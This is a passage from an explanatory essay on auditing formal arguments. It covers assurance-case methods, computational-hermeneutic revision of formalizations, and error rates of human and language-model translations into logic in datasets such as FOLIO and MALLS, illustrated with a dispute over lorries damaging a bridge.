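Suppose a photograph shows cracks in the arches. The chance of seeing cracks might be 90% if lorries damage the bridge, but still 80% if they don't, because frost also cracks old bridges. The photograph therefore scores only 0.06. For a gauge reading that shows a new crack opening as a lorry crosses, the chances might be 90% and 5%, which would give a score of 0.89. These figures are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to numbers. Even so, to make the comparison, the author has to consider what else could have produced the evidence.

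*On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (Rushby, 2015) proposes accepting evidence as a premise once it crosses a threshold of credibility. Relying on that threshold alone would be unsafe for a long argument, so Assurance 2.0 also calculates how doubts about the premises add up.

The empty repair has a legitimate use in this method. While a case is incomplete, its writers may add an unsupported premise labelled "something missing here", which makes the step deductive and reminds everyone that it still needs work. A formalizer could label bridging premises in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest having a separate team write a *countercase*, an assurance case for the opposite claim. In the bridge dispute, the haulier would have a motive to write one.

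Few people seem to use the method so far. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named the method as a way to gain confidence. The paper also leaves open whether the numerical estimates are worth the effort.

### Revising a formalization against other arguments

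An auditor who translates a premise back into English may find that several formulas fit the sentence. In *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) choose between such formulas by checking which other arguments each would make valid, using two criteria from the philosophers Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda. A formalization is *reliable* if it does not make intuitively bad arguments valid, and it is more *ambitious* the more intuitively good arguments it makes valid.

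Take the sentence "heavy lorries damage the bridge" and three possible readings:

| Reading | "The brewery's lorry is heavy, so it damages the bridge" (good) | "So bicycles damage the bridge" (bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Some heavy lorry damages the bridge | Invalid | Invalid |
| Every heavy lorry damages the bridge | Valid | Invalid |
| Everything damages the bridge | Valid | Valid |

The first reading is not ambitious enough and the third is unreliable, but the second is both reliable and ambitious enough. People judge which arguments are good, and automated provers and model finders work out which arguments each reading makes valid.

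In the full method, a person writes a rough formalization, and the computer tests whether the argument is valid, whether its premises are consistent, and whether it is circular or has premises it doesn't need. The person then revises the formulas, definitions or logic and runs the tests again. Changing one sentence can affect the best reading of another, so the whole argument needs retesting after each revision.

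Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used this method on an ontological argument by the philosopher E. J. Lowe, who reasoned from the existence of necessary abstract things to a necessary concrete being. Their first version had consistent premises and proved several intermediate conclusions, but the model finder Nitpick found a counterexample to the final conclusion. The argument became valid in the second series of revisions, but they continued to a seventh because they also wanted it to be philosophically satisfactory. The final version is simpler and needs only a logic in which accessibility between possible worlds is symmetric, whereas the first assumed all of S5.

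They also separate *meaning postulates*, which state how the author uses words, from factual premises. This helps an auditor because the two need different support. For example, "Whatever weakens the arches damages the bridge" may only explain what the author means by "damage". If so, the auditor should check whether the author uses the word that way throughout, since measuring the bridge can't settle the matter.

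The method has a serious drawback for auditing a bad argument. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller apply the principle of charity by assuming from the start that the conclusion follows and discarding formalizations in which it does not. This makes sense for interpreting a philosopher who probably had a valid argument in mind. But if the original argument has a gap, the loop continues until somebody fills it. An auditor who uses the method should keep the first faithful version, even if it is invalid, and report what later versions added.

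### Errors that survive a division of labour

Having one model write the formalization and another write the proof makes it easy to spot a premise that the prover adds. It does not prevent mistakes in the formalization, and Kim and colleagues traced DeepSeek-R1's extra errors to that step. If the formalization reverses a conditional, the prover will produce a valid proof of a different argument from the original.

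Requiring three independent translations to agree reduced ARc's wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also reduced correct approvals from 317 to 169. The three translation models can still make the same translation error, and they all rely on the same policy rules.

People aren't reliable enough to serve as the final check either. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two datasets that researchers use to test translation into logic. It found incorrect formulas in 117 of 275 entries from FOLIO, a dataset made by human annotators, and in 42 of 100 from MALLS. GPT-4 wrote the MALLS formulas, but the sample came from a portion that the dataset's creators said humans had checked.

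The 42.5% error rate for FOLIO's human translations is the share of entries with errors, not the share of sentences. Of the 275 entries, 73 are stories of about six sentences each, and one bad formula makes the whole story count as wrong. That is the right standard for an argument, because one mistranslated premise can be enough to change the verdict. Most of the errors were in meaning, such as lost information or a misplaced "every", and would not stop a solver from running. Only 29 of the 117 faulty entries failed on syntax.

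Some sentences have no single correct translation. The two reviewers, both trained in logic, considered 18% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries ambiguous. Before discussion, they disagreed on 9% of FOLIO entries and 7% of MALLS entries about whether the original formula was correct.

These errors affected language models' scores. Gemma 4 31B's measured accuracy rose from 51% to 74% on the corrected FOLIO data. Brunello and colleagues also changed 17 of the dataset's labels for whether a conclusion follows. Most of Kim and colleagues' problems came from FOLIO, so a few of the answers counted as wrong in their experiment may have been right.

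A third collection, of student exercises about geometric blocks, had no incorrect formulas in its 213 entries. Instructors had validated the entries with an automatic tool, and the exercises used a fixed vocabulary, unlike an argument about lorries.

Language models can at least help human reviewers choose what to check first. Gemma wrongly rejected only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas. If reviewers started with the entries it flagged, they would have to check about 20% of the dataset to make 90% of it correct. In random order, they would have to check 76%. This calculation assumes that reviewers correct every error in the entries they check, which is doubtful because the reviewers disagreed with each other.

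### Where checking has to stop

Supporting a premise takes another argument, which has premises of its own. The engineer's report supports the claim about damage only if her gauges were accurate and the weights on the lorries' papers were correct. Someone could formalize that argument too, get a certificate for it and check its premises. The support for any premise must go on forever, return to a claim it started from, or stop at something that people accept without further argument, and only the last is useful to a council.

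Rushby allows a formal safety case to stop at a rule equivalent to "because an expert says so", with the expert's explanation attached. He recommends breaking large appeals to expert judgment into smaller claims connected by explicit reasoning. The council could replace "the engineer says so" with her readings, the calibration records and a standard theory of arches. The council would still be trusting people, but about narrower matters that others can check.

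Support for a factual premise can reasonably stop at an observation that both sides can make. The haulier and the councillor disagree about lorries, but they can read the same gauge. No measurement can show that whatever damages the bridge should be barred, so support for that rule has to end in agreement on some broader principle. If they cannot agree, the council will have to vote, which decides what the council does but doesn't show that the rule is right.

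How much to check depends on the decision. Under Assurance 2.0, checking can stop once no remaining doubt would change the decision. A two-week trial ban needs less evidence than a permanent one that would close the cement works.

Rushby suspects that showing engineers have overlooked nothing will be much harder than showing that what they wrote down is true. In a deductive argument, an overlooked fact makes some premise false. The lorries that bring oxygen to the hospital are a counterexample to the rule about barring, even if nobody on the council has thought of them. No step of the audit will reveal that fact by itself, so the council should send the list of premises to the people who depend on the bridge, including the hospital.
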